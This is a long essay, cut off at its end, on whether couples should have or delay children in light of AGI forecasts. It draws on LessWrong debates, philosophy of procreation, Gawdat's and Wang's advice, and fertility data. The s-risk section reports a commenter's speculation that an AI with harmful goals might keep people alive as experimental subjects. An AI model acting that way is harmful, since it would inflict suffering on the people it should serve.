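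One commenter in the thread thought that the movement had been more hostile to having children in its early days, and hadn't seen any hostility for years. Salamon worried in her own thread that waiting until after the singularity to have children might be the standard thing to say in some circles. Both may be right, since people can feel pressure from their own principles even when nobody around them disapproves. Rodriguez, for instance, described struggling to square having a child with her values.

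### Antinatalism and agency

Nadia Asparouhova criticised these norms from outside in *Cultivating agency*, an essay she wrote during the 2022 US Senate campaign. She respected antinatalists who reached their view by moral reasoning, but objected to a newer antinatalism that people absorb from a movement without ever deciding on it. She saw this among people worried about climate change, effective altruists and people worried about AGI. Salamon was similarly suspicious of claims of emergency in general. She thought urgent messages spread partly because people feel pressed to pass them on, and that people should treat a claim that an emergency requires something of them a bit like a request for money.

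As an example of how AGI discourages people from having children, Asparouhova cites an anonymous 23-year-old man in the UK who put his chance of dying from AI in the next 30 years at 41%. She writes that it is understandable not to plan on children with such odds, but she quotes nothing from him about having any. If the 41% risk were spread evenly over the 30 years, a child born when he wrote would have a 27% chance of dying from AI before 18, well below the historical average for child deaths.

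Asparouhova argues that such movements see children as a cost because their members don't believe people can solve the world's problems. She recommends teaching agency, the belief that one can change one's circumstances. She hopes people who have it will see their children as future problem-solvers instead of victims. Her account may fit someone who reads about AI risk and despairs, but the argument for urgent work appeals most to people with a great deal of agency. Salamon, for example, put off having a child in 2016 because she thought her own work could make a difference.

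Asparouhova partly concedes this in a footnote, where she suggests that people who fear AGI may believe strongly in what the present generation can do and little in what the next one can. But their low expectations of the next generation follow from their timelines. If AGI arrives in 2030, a child born in 2022 will be eight, too young to help however much agency their parents have taught them. To answer this, she would have to show that the timelines are wrong, which her essay doesn't try to do.

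### People outside the field

Most people who worry about AI don't work on it, and a teacher or nurse who gives up having a child doesn't make AI safer by doing so. Mowshowitz (2023) reached a similar conclusion about nuclear war in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. Employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, famously didn't pay into retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Mowshowitz thought a small but real risk of annihilation shouldn't radically change what people do unless their actions affect that risk.

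Even within the field, the argument for putting work before children applies to fewer people than feel bound by it. Salamon had seen effective altruists burn themselves out in more or less random machine-learning internships because they thought AI risk required it, and didn't think this made sense. Most people at that stage can't know whether they will ever have much influence on how AI turns out, so forgoing children for the work would mean accepting a certain loss for a small chance of making a difference.

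Outsiders could still donate the money they would spend on a child, an argument effective altruists made before AGI seemed close. Asparouhova reports that some of them point out that the cost of raising one child could save dozens or even hundreds of lives if donated to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The Brookings Institution estimated in 2022 that a middle-income American couple would spend about $310,000 on raising a child to 17. At roughly $5,000 for each life saved, a commonly cited figure for the best health charities, that comes to about 62 lives. This argument doesn't depend on AGI, and it applies equally to spending on a large house or an early retirement.

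## Would you have a baby in 2024? Weighing the possible futures

In late December 2023, a LessWrong user asked whether having a baby now was a good idea, given how fast AI was advancing and the prospect of unemployment, international conflict and extinction. The user had just read a post on X by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had asked for the birth year of the last person who would ever be "employable at intellectual labor", and suggested 2016 or 2020. The user also asked how to raise the subject with someone unfamiliar with LessWrong, and what to do if waiting several years wasn't an option.

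A year earlier, Yoreth had asked only about a child who dies young. The new question also included futures in which the child grows up, but in a poorer, crueller or jobless world, which makes it harder to answer.

### The freeroll

One commenter advised people to have a child if they would have wanted one without the recent progress in AI, calling the decision "basically a freeroll", a poker term for a position in which a player can win but can't lose. The commenter reasoned that if researchers learn to make superintelligence safe, the child grows up in something like a utopia. If Yudkowsky is right and superintelligence kills everyone soon after it appears, it doesn't really matter whether the couple had a child. If strong AGI is decades away, the couple have an ordinary family.

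In decision theory, one option dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every possible future and better in some. If having a child dominated not having one, a couple could decide without knowing how likely each future is. That is attractive to couples who have looked at the forecasts and don't trust any of them. But if having the child would be a mistake in even one plausible future, the dominance argument fails and they need the probabilities.

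Mowshowitz had given the same advice that March for different reasons. He thinks children are valuable and make the world better even if the world then ends. He wrote that they give parents hope and something to protect, and teach them things that help them think about AI. He made an exception for the very few people who are uniquely placed to reduce the danger, and told his readers that they weren't among them. He also thought children would interfere with those people's work less than they fear, since there is a limit to how much creative work anyone can do in a day.

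His advice on children follows from his broader view that a normal life is worth living even for people who think disaster is likely and near. A normal future could still happen, and he thinks being unprepared for it makes people miserable in the meantime. He also sees no good way to sacrifice a lot in a normal future for a better time in a strange one. Going without a child is a clear example of such a sacrifice, since the couple lose a great deal if the future is normal and gain little if AI kills everyone.

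Someone who appears to be Mowshowitz later wrote on the LessWrong copy of the post that he no longer fully endorsed everything in it, but that its core messages still seemed true. A reader replied that the passage allowing for AI to stall or be held back by regulation already seemed much less applicable. The reader's point weakens Mowshowitz's advice about careers more than his advice about children, which he meant to apply even if the world ends.

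### The futures in between

Other commenters first objected to the claim that a child makes no difference if everyone dies. One said that parents who expect their child to die will live with much more anguish than people who expect only their own death. Another said that being born might matter to the child. A parent then asked their two older children, aged nine and seven, and both said they were very glad to have been born even if everyone died in the next few years. The parent of a four-year-old thought that 20 good years followed by an AI apocalypse would still be a pretty good deal.

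The two parents support the freeroll's conclusion but not its reasoning. If a short childhood is worth having, then having a child makes a difference for the better even if the world ends. If the parents' anguish also counts, part of the difference is bad. Either way, the couple have to weigh that future too.

The freeroll argument is weakest on "intermediate outcomes", which the commenter who proposed it had conceded exist. Someone pointed out that rapid extinction is only one scenario among many, and that in others people survive while the world keeps getting worse. One commenter gave the example of a totalitarian state that uses AI to make itself permanent. This seemed less like science fiction to the commenter than extinction did, because extreme totalitarian states have already existed, and such a state might well torture people. Another commenter, who expected superintelligence within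 five years, thought life could become very bad for people simply because they would be competing with AI.

People disagreed more about war. A sceptic of short timelines hadn't seen a convincing account of how AI would make international conflict worse, and thought drones would kill fewer civilians than older weapons. Someone else replied that the AI race was already worsening the conflict between the United States and China.

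Then a commenter asked the parent of the four-year-old whether enough suffering at the end of a life could outweigh 20 good years. The parent said they basically weren't considering that possibility because they didn't know of any arguments that such an ending was likely, but they understood why someone who expected a miserable future might not have a child. So the advice depends on how likely miserable futures are, which the freeroll argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

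### A sum in good years

The example calculation below shows how much the answer depends on the bad futures. Its probabilities are invented, and its unit is one good year of the child's life.

| What happens to the child | Chance | Value in good years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies at 8 in a catastrophe | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| Lives a good life of 80 years | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Lives a hard life | 19% | 20 | 3.8 |
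| Suffers extremely | 1% | −X | −0.01X |

The total is 46.2 − 0.01X, which is positive as long as X is less than 4,620. So the 1% chance of extreme suffering outweighs everything else only if that suffering would cancel more than 4,620 good years. That would take about 46 years of suffering if each year cancels 100 good years, or about 4.6 years if each cancels 1,000.

Without the last row, every contribution is positive whatever the probabilities, which explains why the freeroll seems so convincing. Hard lives alone don't easily make the total negative, either. If the hard life were worth −20 instead of 20, the first three rows would still add up to 38.6.

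Changing the chance of extinction has a moderate effect. Doubling it to 60% and lowering the chance of a good life to 20% reduces the required X from 4,620 to 2,460. The chance of extreme suffering matters far more. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1%, and moving the other 0.9% to the hard life, raises the required X to about 46,000. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore reach opposite answers because they disagree about the chance of an outcome they both think is unlikely.

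Some people would reject the sum altogether. Adding up the rows assumes that never existing is worth zero and that each good year is a reason to create the child. People who accept the procreation asymmetry deny the second assumption, though many of them would let good years cancel bad ones. Velleman would object to adding years at all, because he thinks a life's value depends on its shape. Others think no number of good years can make up for extreme suffering. For them X is infinite, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of such suffering is enough reason not to have the child. But the same reasoning would have ruled out having children long before AI, since every child has faced some small chance of torture.

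The sum is also neutral about risk. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) discusses philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, in which a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that chance as the weight. The child has a 99% chance of doing better than extreme suffering, a 69% chance of getting at least the hard life and a 50% chance of the good one, so the weights are about 0.98, 0.48 and 0.25. The total becomes 28.6 − 0.0199X, which turns negative once X passes only about 1,435.

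Parents take the risk on someone else's behalf, so whether they should be this cautious is a separate question. Some philosophers think we should play it safe when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. Mogensen argues against extending this rule to choices about all future generations. He says no known way of combining different people's interests both fits the rule and gives acceptable results when the choice affects how many people will exist. A couple choosing for one child don't have to combine the interests of billions, so the case for caution is probably stronger for them.

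The sum also leaves out the parents. A commenter expecting a second child had once assumed that having a first wouldn't be worth it if the world ended within a few years of the birth. One month after the first child was born, the commenter had a sudden, deep feeling that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. Paul thinks nobody can predict this kind of change. It is evidence about a parent's feelings, but it can't settle what the child is owed.

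### The s-risk objection

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought he had forgotten about s-risks. The commenter was very averse to having children, largely because they saw a non-negligible chance that a child would "suffer unimaginably". Other readers were unconvinced. One said most people on the forum thought people alive today were very unlikely to suffer in that way. The s-risk examples that researchers discuss often involve other victims, such as computer processes that can feel pain.

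Someone answered that an AI with harmful goals might not choose to kill everyone. Keeping people alive, or keeping copies of them, would take very few resources, and the AI might find them slightly more useful as subjects for experiments. This explains how such a future could happen, not that it is likely. An AI that wanted information about people might have better ways to get it, and it would need a reason to keep the subjects suffering.

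When another reader asked for sources, the objector listed several, including a podcast and a 2017 talk. On the podcast, Kaj Sotala said that some people at his institute, which studied these risks, thought extreme suffering might be even more likely than extinction, though he added that this depended on many assumptions. In the talk, Max Daniel argued that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction from AI.

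Neither estimate can be used to fill in the last row of the table. A parent needs the probability that one particular child, born in the 2020s, will be a victim of an s-risk, which nobody in the exchange estimated. It could be far lower than the probability of an s-risk of any kind. As the objector acknowledged, people mean different things by the term. By common definitions, 1,000 copies of today's Earth would count as an s-risk because they would contain 1,000 times as much suffering, even if they contained more happiness than suffering. The victims could also be wild animals on other planets.

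The objector also mentioned that a child might live for billions of years in utopia. Anyone who allows for centuries of suffering should also allow for centuries of happiness. Suppose that one percentage point of the 50% chance of a good life becomes a chance of an extremely long one, worth Y good years. The total is then 45.4 + 0.01Y − 0.01X, which is negative only if X exceeds Y by more than 4,540. The decision then depends almost entirely on two outcomes that nobody can estimate, and a couple could reasonably conclude that the arithmetic is no longer useful.

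Another reader asked whether the s-risk argument would also give people who already exist a reason to stop living. The objector replied that staying alive despite a risk is different from imposing it on a new being. The distinction is sound, because living people have plans, attachments and an interest in continuing to live, which someone who is never conceived does not. It also makes the objection about who is entitled to take the risk rather than how large the risk is.

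### Taking risks for someone who can't agree

Shiffrin's parable of the gold cubes concerns this entitlement. Her argument relies on a distinction between preventing harm and providing what she calls pure benefits. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to save them from drowning, but not to give them a better memory or 20 extra IQ points, even if they would be better off overall. Having a child looks more like the second case, because the child isn't in any danger before it exists.

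Most parents would answer that their child would have agreed to be born if anyone could have asked. Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, argues that this answer fails. People accept guesses about consent when the aim is to avert something worse, as in the rescue, but Singh thinks such guesses have much less authority when someone causes serious harm only to confer benefits. On this view, the two children who said they were glad to be alive haven't shown that their parents had permission, just as the man with the broken arm may be glad of the gold without having agreed to the injury. The children also answered before any catastrophe had happened, and a child in the last row of the table might answer differently.

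Shiffrin thinks people may have children if they commit to sharing or relieving the burdens their children will bear. Singh doubts that this is enough, because compensating someone later doesn't make the original harm permissible. David DeGrazia, whom Singh discusses, takes a milder view that distinguishes imposing a harm on children from exposing them to it. The distinction suits the AI case, since most parents have no part in building the systems they fear. Singh replies that the child's lack of consent is a problem either way.

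Rivka Weinberg, a philosopher at Scripps College, agrees that parents take a risk with someone else's life. "When you create somebody, you impose all the risks of life on them," she told Quartz for *When is it immoral to have children?* Unlike Singh, she thinks parents may assume consent, because children can't give it. Her book *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2016) sets two conditions for having a child. The parents must want to raise, love and nurture the child, and it must not be irrational for them to accept the same risk at their own birth in exchange for being allowed to impose it on their children.

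The second condition requires people to assume that they will exist, which rules out Mowshowitz's argument that a short life is better than none. Weinberg thinks existence is neither a benefit nor a harm but is needed for either, so she would also reject the zero in the sum. On her test, a couple facing the risks in the table should ask whether they would accept a 30% chance of dying at eight, along with the other dangers, in return for the freedom to have children in such a world. The risk of early death alone would take an average of 21.6 years off a good life of 80 years.

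Weinberg's views on inherited disease suggest that this risk is too high. She thinks people shouldn't have a child when there is a substantial risk of Tay-Sachs, which usually kills in early childhood. If both parents carry the gene, the chance is 25%, which is below the 30% in the table. But children with Tay-Sachs decline for years before they die, whereas a sudden catastrophe might end a healthy childhood. Carriers are also a small group, while a ban based on AI would apply to everyone. Weinberg is more lenient about poverty because poor people would otherwise have to give up being parents. She thinks they may have one or two children but not six. Someone who fears AI could make a similar case for a small family.

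Jensen, in a review of *The Risk of a Lifetime*, complained that Weinberg never explains why a 25% chance of disease is too high when 5% might not be. This matters here because Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over a childhood, comes to about 17%, between those two figures. Weinberg's test excludes only risks that would be irrational to accept, and reasonable people disagree about which those are. It probably rules out having a child at Soares's odds and allows it at Metaculus's, but many worried couples' estimates are somewhere in between.

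Weinberg's condition about motives is easier to apply. Mowshowitz mentions that other people take you more seriously when you have children, and one commenter in the 2023 thread recommended having children because it makes people care more about the future. Weinberg would accept these as side effects, but not as the reason for having a child.

Consent isn't a problem for people who adopt, because the child already exists and will face whatever AI brings whether or not anyone adopts them. A 34-year-old reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that they had become less likely to have biological children and more likely to adopt. AI was only part of the reason, since the reader's partner was older and they wouldn't be ready for three years. A couple who want to raise a child but can't accept creating one would have a good reason to consider adoption, whenever they expect AGI.

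### A child who may never have a job

Yudkowsky's remark was literally about work. His dates imply that AI will take over paid intellectual work by around 2038 to 2042, when people born in 2016 and 2020 turn 22. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the median Metaculus forecast, and replaced all such workers at once, the last people to start an intellectual job at 18 would be those born in 2012. The change will probably be slower, since Metaculus forecasters expect many Americans to still have jobs five years after AGI.

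The sceptic of short timelines in the 2023 thread recommended teaching children mathematics, programming and machine learning, and doubted that AI would fully automate programming within 30 years. Kokotajlo now expects AI to be able to replace programmers by mid-2028. Commenters on Mowshowitz's post looked for jobs where customers want a human, but disagreed about which jobs those were. One suggested therapists, tutors and childcare workers. Another thought AI could replace therapists and tutors within a few years, and was more confident about childcare, plumbing and construction.

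Even if all these guesses are wrong and the child never finds a job, that wouldn't make their life bad. Most people in history never did paid intellectual work, and few of Yudkowsky's readers would say that farmers or cleaners shouldn't have been born. Paid work matters because it brings money, standing and purpose, so the question is whether the child could get these in other ways.

Money is the most urgent concern. One parent in the thread didn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, and thought she would have a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures they considered possible, partly because she wouldn't need to work. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that once people have an income from investments, welfare or charity, it hardly matters whether they are employable. But that depends on governments or the owners of AI sharing the wealth, which could make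 the difference between the good life and the hard one in the table. Mowshowitz thought starting with capital would be very important in some changed worlds, which gives worried parents a reason to save for a child.

Purpose is harder to replace for some people than for others. The philosopher Harvey Lederman considers the lives of great mathematicians and explorers in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. If machines make all the discoveries, nobody can live a life devoted to discovery. Part of Lederman would like to believe this would be an irreparable loss, but he has come to think that being first matters less than what a discovery leads to, including the joy it brings. A child could get that joy from a proof a machine found years earlier. Parents who built their own lives around research may feel the loss, but their child might never have wanted such a life.

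One commenter in the thread thought that fearing a child will be unable to do intellectual work because of AI is very similar to fearing the same thing because of an intellectual disability. In the commenter's view, people who would love a child with such a disability are ready to be parents, whether or not AI is smarter than their child. The commenter added that people whose wish for a child depends on how its abilities compare with others' should ask themselves whether they would want someone they love to grow up in a home with parents like that.

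This is a good answer to parents who are mainly disappointed that their child won't have an impressive career. It is less helpful to parents who worry about how the child will live, because loving a child doesn't pay for its food. The two situations also differ. If AI made everyone unemployable, the child would be no worse off than its classmates and might escape the stigma that many disabled people face. But disabled people who can't earn a living rely largely on support paid for by other people's work. With few human earners left to pay for anyone's support, the child would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

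In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) discussed serious disease and disability and concluded that being born can rarely count as an injury to the child under the philosopher Joel Feinberg's strict conditions. They instead proposed a principle of parental responsibility, under which it could be wrong to have a child in extremely adverse conditions even when the birth isn't an injury. Life without an office job is nowhere near that adverse, but life in a country that lets its unemployed go hungry might be.

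## Waiting to have children: Mo Gawdat's advice and Alexandr Wang's plan

A couple who can't decide whether to have a child before AGI arrives can put the decision off. Two technologists have publicly argued for waiting. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, wanted people to wait until the dangers were clearer. Alexandr Wang, who left his own company in 2025 to lead Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to wait for a technology he would like his children to have.

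### A couple of years

Gawdat gave his advice on 1 June 2023, in an interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. He talked mostly about job losses, the race between AI companies and the slowness of governments. Near the end, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he suggested that people without children should "maybe wait a couple of years" for a bit of certainty, and that people who had children should go and kiss them. When Bartlett asked if AI was the reason, Gawdat said it was bigger than that, and described a "perfect storm" of economic trouble, geopolitics, climate change and AI. He asked whether people who really loved their children would want to expose them to all this.

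Gawdat argues that the world is about to change greatly, that nobody can tell yet whether for better or worse, and that people would lose little by waiting a short while and might find out which. Press reports made the advice sound harsher. In the Euronews article *Hold off from having kids*, Palmer (2023) quoted him as saying that the risks were "so bad" that people should hold off.

Gawdat feared what people would do with AI before it was in charge, not that machines would kill the child. He put the chance of robots hunting people in the streets at zero, and thought AI was very unlikely to wipe people out in any other way for at least 50 years. He told Bartlett that he wouldn't bring his son, who had died, back into the world at that time, partly because his son had absorbed other people's pain and there was more of it to come.

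Gawdat expected very unfamiliar times until the end of the 2040s. A child conceived after a two-year wait would be in its early twenties by then, so by his own forecast the wait wouldn't spare it any of the bad years while it was growing up. In the same interview he said that AI was no more certain to hurt him than a car was to hit him as he left the building, and that such threats were a call to live. He didn't explain why that applied to people with children but not to people who wanted them.

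By August 2025, when Gawdat talked to Bartlett again, he no longer believed that people could change course. In The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), another transcript, he predicted a dystopia of 12 to 15 years that had already begun and would clearly worsen in 2027. He blamed the dystopia on people's use of AI and expected things to improve once AI took over completely. Fortune (2025) reported that he also called the idea that AI would create enough new jobs "100% crap". In June 2026 he claimed that AGI had already arrived and that 30% of jobs would disappear by 2027, according to The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), the notes for a later episode.

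A couple who followed Gawdat's advice in 2023 would have started trying in mid-2025, just before he announced that the dystopia was unavoidable. If the dystopia is counted from that interview, it would end between 2037 and 2040. A woman who was 30 when he first told people to wait would then be 44 to 47, when most women can no longer conceive with their own eggs. His advice depended on the uncertainty clearing up quickly. For him it did, but he became more certain that the bad years he had wanted couples to avoid were coming.

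### Wang's plan

Wang described his plan in June 2025 on The Shawn Ryan Show, an interview podcast. He was 28 and had built up Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. He stepped down that month to head Meta's new superintelligence division, as Harry Booth reported in TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*.

Wang said he wanted to wait to have children until brain-computer interfaces start working. These devices connect the brain to a computer by reading its signals and sometimes stimulating it. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. Wang reasoned that the brain is far more adaptable in about the first seven years of life than later, so children who grow up with an implant would learn to use it almost as part of their own brain. He thought that adults could never do this, and that children born too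 early would miss the chance.

Wang takes the dangers of AI seriously. In March 2025 he co-wrote a policy paper that called superintelligence the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb. But he didn't give danger as his reason for waiting. Gawdat advised waiting until the future looked safer, while Wang would wait even if he were sure that AI would go well.

He doesn't seem to have publicly changed his plan since. Olson (2026) still described it in the present tense in a January Bloomberg Opinion column, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*.

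### Whether young brains would adapt to an implant

Wang is right that young brains are unusually adaptable. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Neuroplasticity and the Livewired Brain*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman said that children under about seven who lose half of their brain to surgery function well apart from a slight limp on the opposite side of the body. These cases show that a young brain can reorganise itself after a loss, but not that a healthy brain can gain extra abilities from a machine.

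Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve of deaf people, are a closer comparison. Anu Sharma, Michael Dorman and Anthony Spahr (2002) measured the brain's responses to sound in children who were born deaf and later received an implant. Children who got the implant by the age of three and a half usually had normal responses within months, while most of those who got it after seven didn't. So at least one electronic device has to be implanted early in life for the brain to make full use of it, and the cut-off is close to the one Wang gave.

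But the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that holds the electrodes, is already its adult size at birth, while the brain roughly doubles in size in the first year. A device with wires in the cortex would have to stay in place while the tissue around it grew. Even in Neuralink's first patient, who was an adult, some of the threads pulled out of position.

### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. By 28 January 2026 it had 21 participants worldwide, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's own announcements. By November it had more than 30, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If the November count was just above 30, the company had added about one participant a month since January. Musk had promised high-volume production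 and almost fully automated surgery for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*.

All of them have serious disabilities. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one active trial for people with quadriplegia who want to control a computer or robotic arm, another for people with severe speech impairments, and an upcoming one for people with severe vision loss. The first trial accepts only people aged 22 or over. There is no known trial for healthy children, from Neuralink or anyone else. At the end of October, no Neuralink device had regulatory approval for sale.

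In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to apply for approval. The trial will test its implant in people severely paralysed by the nerve disease ALS and follow them for 24 months, so results are unlikely before 2029. Approval would at first cover only people like those in the trial.

The history of cochlear implants gives a rough idea of the next steps. The FDA approved them for adults in 1984, for two-year-olds in 1990, for one-year-olds in 2000 and for nine-month-olds in 2020. If Neuralink won approval for adults in 2030 and took the same 16 years to reach one-year-olds, it would do so in 2046, when Wang would be about 49. Even then, the device would be for children with a disability. Powerful AI could make the research much faster, but it would still take years to see how an implanted child grows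 up.

Another obstacle for healthy children is that American rules generally allow research that exposes children to substantial risk only if it could benefit those children directly, and present implants offer a healthy child little. Some of Neuralink's participants control a cursor about as fast as able-bodied people do with a mouse, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is remarkable for someone who can't move, but a healthy child can already do these things by hand.

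A more basic difficulty is that each thread Neuralink pushes into the cortex displaces brain tissue, as the trade publication Inside BCI notes in *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent describes an alternative in which neurons grown outside the body lie on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. A patent is not evidence that this works in people, but the method might suit a growing brain better than threads.

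### The criticism

Olson asked her readers whether they would have a chip implanted to make them more intelligent if it were safe. She presented Wang's plan alongside Musk's claim that implants will help people keep pace with superintelligent AI, and her headline warned that such a boost has a downside. Her question assumes the implant is safe, which matters most to a parent, but nobody has shown that an implant is safe for a healthy child.

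Two years before Wang's interview, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that many non-disabled people would want a brain implant. Cowen (2023) pointed out that AI was improving very fast and needed no surgery. He thought the main advantage of a direct connection was speed, and that extreme speed matters mostly in competitions such as sports and games. Chatbot use supports his point, since reading and thinking usually take longer than typing the question. His argument is weaker if implants could one day improve memory or reasoning, but none does so now.

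Giving a healthy baby brain surgery for an advantage also raises an ethical objection. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that parents shouldn't close off important choices that a child could make as an adult. Wang could answer that waiting for the child's consent also closes off a choice, if an adult brain can't learn to use the implant fully. That reply depends on the benefit being large and the surgery safe, whereas a child who waits keeps a healthy brain.

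Wang's plan also has a logical gap. If the adaptable period lasts about seven years, a child born in 2027 could still benefit from an implant in 2033. Waiting gives the child an advantage only if the technology arrives later than that, or if an implant works much better in a baby than in a six-year-old. If the technology arrives much later, many couples could no longer be able to have children by then.

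### What five years cost

In *Realizing a Desired Family Size* (*Human Reproduction*, 2015), Habbema and colleagues simulated couples who start trying for a child at different ages. Their model accounts for the way conception becomes less likely, and miscarriage and sterility more likely, as the woman gets older. For a 90% chance of having one child without in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the couple should start by the time she is 32. For a 75% chance they can wait until she is 37, and for 50% until she is 41. For two children, the ages are 27, 34 and 38. IVF adds one to four years to each of these ages.

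The table gives two couples' chances of having the family they want if they start now or wait five years. The woman in the first couple would be 30 or 35 when they start, and the woman in the second would be 36 or 41. Figures for ages between those in the study assume that the chance declines evenly from one reported age to the next.

| Goal | Start at 30 | Start at 35 | Start at 36 | Start at 41 |
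|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child, no IVF | over 90% | 81% | 78% | 50% |
| One child, with IVF | over 90% | 90% | 86% | 58% |
| Two children, no IVF | 84% | 69% | 63% | under 50% |
| Two children, with IVF | over 90% | 75% | 69% | under 50% |

Without IVF, the younger couple's chance of having one child falls by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the older couple's by 28. IVF can largely make up for the delay for the younger couple, but not for the older one. Among women using their own eggs in the early 2020s, a single egg retrieval led to a birth about 54% of the time for those under 35, 40% at 35 to 37, 27% at 38 to 40 and 13% at 41 or 42, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, which collects results from most American clinics.

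Freezing eggs before waiting improves the chance of having a child later, because frozen eggs don't age. Goldman and colleagues (2017) estimated that a woman who freezes 20 mature eggs has a 90% chance of at least one birth from them if she freezes them at 34, 75% at 37, and 37% at 42. But a woman in her late thirties often needs several rounds of treatment to collect 20 eggs. Blakemore and colleagues (2022) followed 543 patients at a New York clinic who returned to use their frozen eggs, typically frozen at 38 and thawed about four years later. Of these patients, 39% had a child from those eggs. Among the women who were under 38 when they froze their eggs and had at least 20 to thaw, 70% did.

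Some people hope that AI will have solved infertility by the time they are ready to have children. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported that they had made human eggs from skin cells. Only about 9% of the fertilised eggs grew into early embryos, and those had the wrong chromosomes. A couple who plan to use such a method are relying on a forecast about fertility treatment as well as one about AGI.

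Men's fertility declines more slowly than women's, so waiting affects them less. A man who puts off having children for 15 years can usually still father a child, but only if his partner is young enough or has frozen eggs.

### What five years buy

Gawdat wanted couples to gain certainty, and a simple calculation helps show whether that would justify waiting. Suppose a couple see a 70% chance of a good future and a 30% chance of a terrible one, and that a child's life has a value of 1 in the good future and −1 in the terrible one. A child born now is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the couple could learn which future was coming, they would have the child only in the good one, and the average would rise to 0.7.

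They have to multiply these values by their chance of having a child. Let q be the probability that the question is settled within five years. If it isn't, they try for a child anyway. Without IVF, the couple who could start at 36 get 0.78 × 0.4 = 0.31 by starting now, and 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3q) by waiting, so waiting is better only if q is above about 75%. For the couple who could start at 30, with an assumed 93% chance of success, waiting is better if q is above about 20%. The same uncertain forecast can therefore justify waiting for the younger couple but not for the older one.

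Waiting helps only if some news would change the couple's mind. If a child's life would be worth having even in the bad future, as Mowshowitz thinks a short life would be, the couple would have the child whatever they learned, so waiting gains them nothing in this calculation. Waiting also does little for people who already fear the future so much that no likely news would reassure them.

Waiting five years may not resolve enough of the uncertainty either. If AGI arrives in late 2030, the median forecast on Metaculus, a couple who wait until late 2031 would know that it came and whether people survived its first year. They might still not know whether their child would have an income or live under a dictatorship. A couple who find the news unclear after two years will be tempted to wait two more, though each delay is riskier than the last. They would do better to agree on an age at which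 they will decide with whatever they know.

If the main danger comes soon and then passes, however, waiting has a clear advantage. The couple would conceive only if humanity survived, so no child of theirs would die in the catastrophe. It is harder to say whether this benefits a child.

### A different child

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. People tell her to wait, because she could give her child a better start later. But each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if she waits even a few months, she will have a different child. The child she has at 14 will have a poor start, but as long as its life is worth living, her decision hasn't made it worse off, because otherwise it would never have existed.

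Gawdat asked people who loved their children whether they would expose them to the perfect storm, as if the same children could be born in either 2024 or 2026. But a couple who waited had a different child, and they didn't spare the child of 2024 anything, because that child never existed. The only exception is a life so bad that it isn't worth living, which a couple can avoid inflicting by waiting.

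Parfit thought the girl had a reason to wait even though nobody would be better off for it, and he proposed a principle he called Q: if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. Julian Savulescu went further in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), arguing that couples who can choose between possible children should have the one whose life they expect to go best. Both principles support Gawdat's and Wang's reasoning if a later child would have a better life.

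Q applies only when the number of children stays the same. In the table, the couple who wait from 36 to 41 see their chance of having a child without IVF fall from 78% to 50%. In 28 cases out of 100, they are therefore choosing between a child now and no child at all. Q doesn't cover those cases, so the couple must ask again whether the happiness a child would have is a reason to create it. People who accept the procreation asymmetry say it isn't.

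Caspar Hare's *Voices from Another World* (2007) offers a way to make sense of Gawdat's appeal to love. People can care about a particular child, or about their child, whoever that turns out to be. A couple who say that they want their child to have a safe life usually mean the second. Waiting can be better for "their child" in this sense, although no particular child benefits. This fits how people plan families, since couples who choose a school district before conceiving do so for whichever child they have. Some philosophers doubt that this kind of concern gives a couple a moral reason to wait, because different people could fill the role of "their child."

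The same puzzle applies to Wang's plan. A child born before implants work couldn't complain that its parents should have waited, because a different child would have been born instead. But if an implant damaged the brain of a child who was born healthy, that child could complain that its parents had harmed it, because the same child would have been better off without the surgery.

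## Julia Wise on raising children who may grow up with AGI

Gawdat advised people who already had children to go and kiss them. Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, wanted to work out what else parents should do. In February 2024 she published *Raising children on the eve of AI* on her blog, Otherwise, and then posted it on LessWrong, where other parents replied. In an October 2025 New York magazine article, *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, Wallace (2025) began with Wise's essay and noted that no bestselling author on child-rearing had asked her question.

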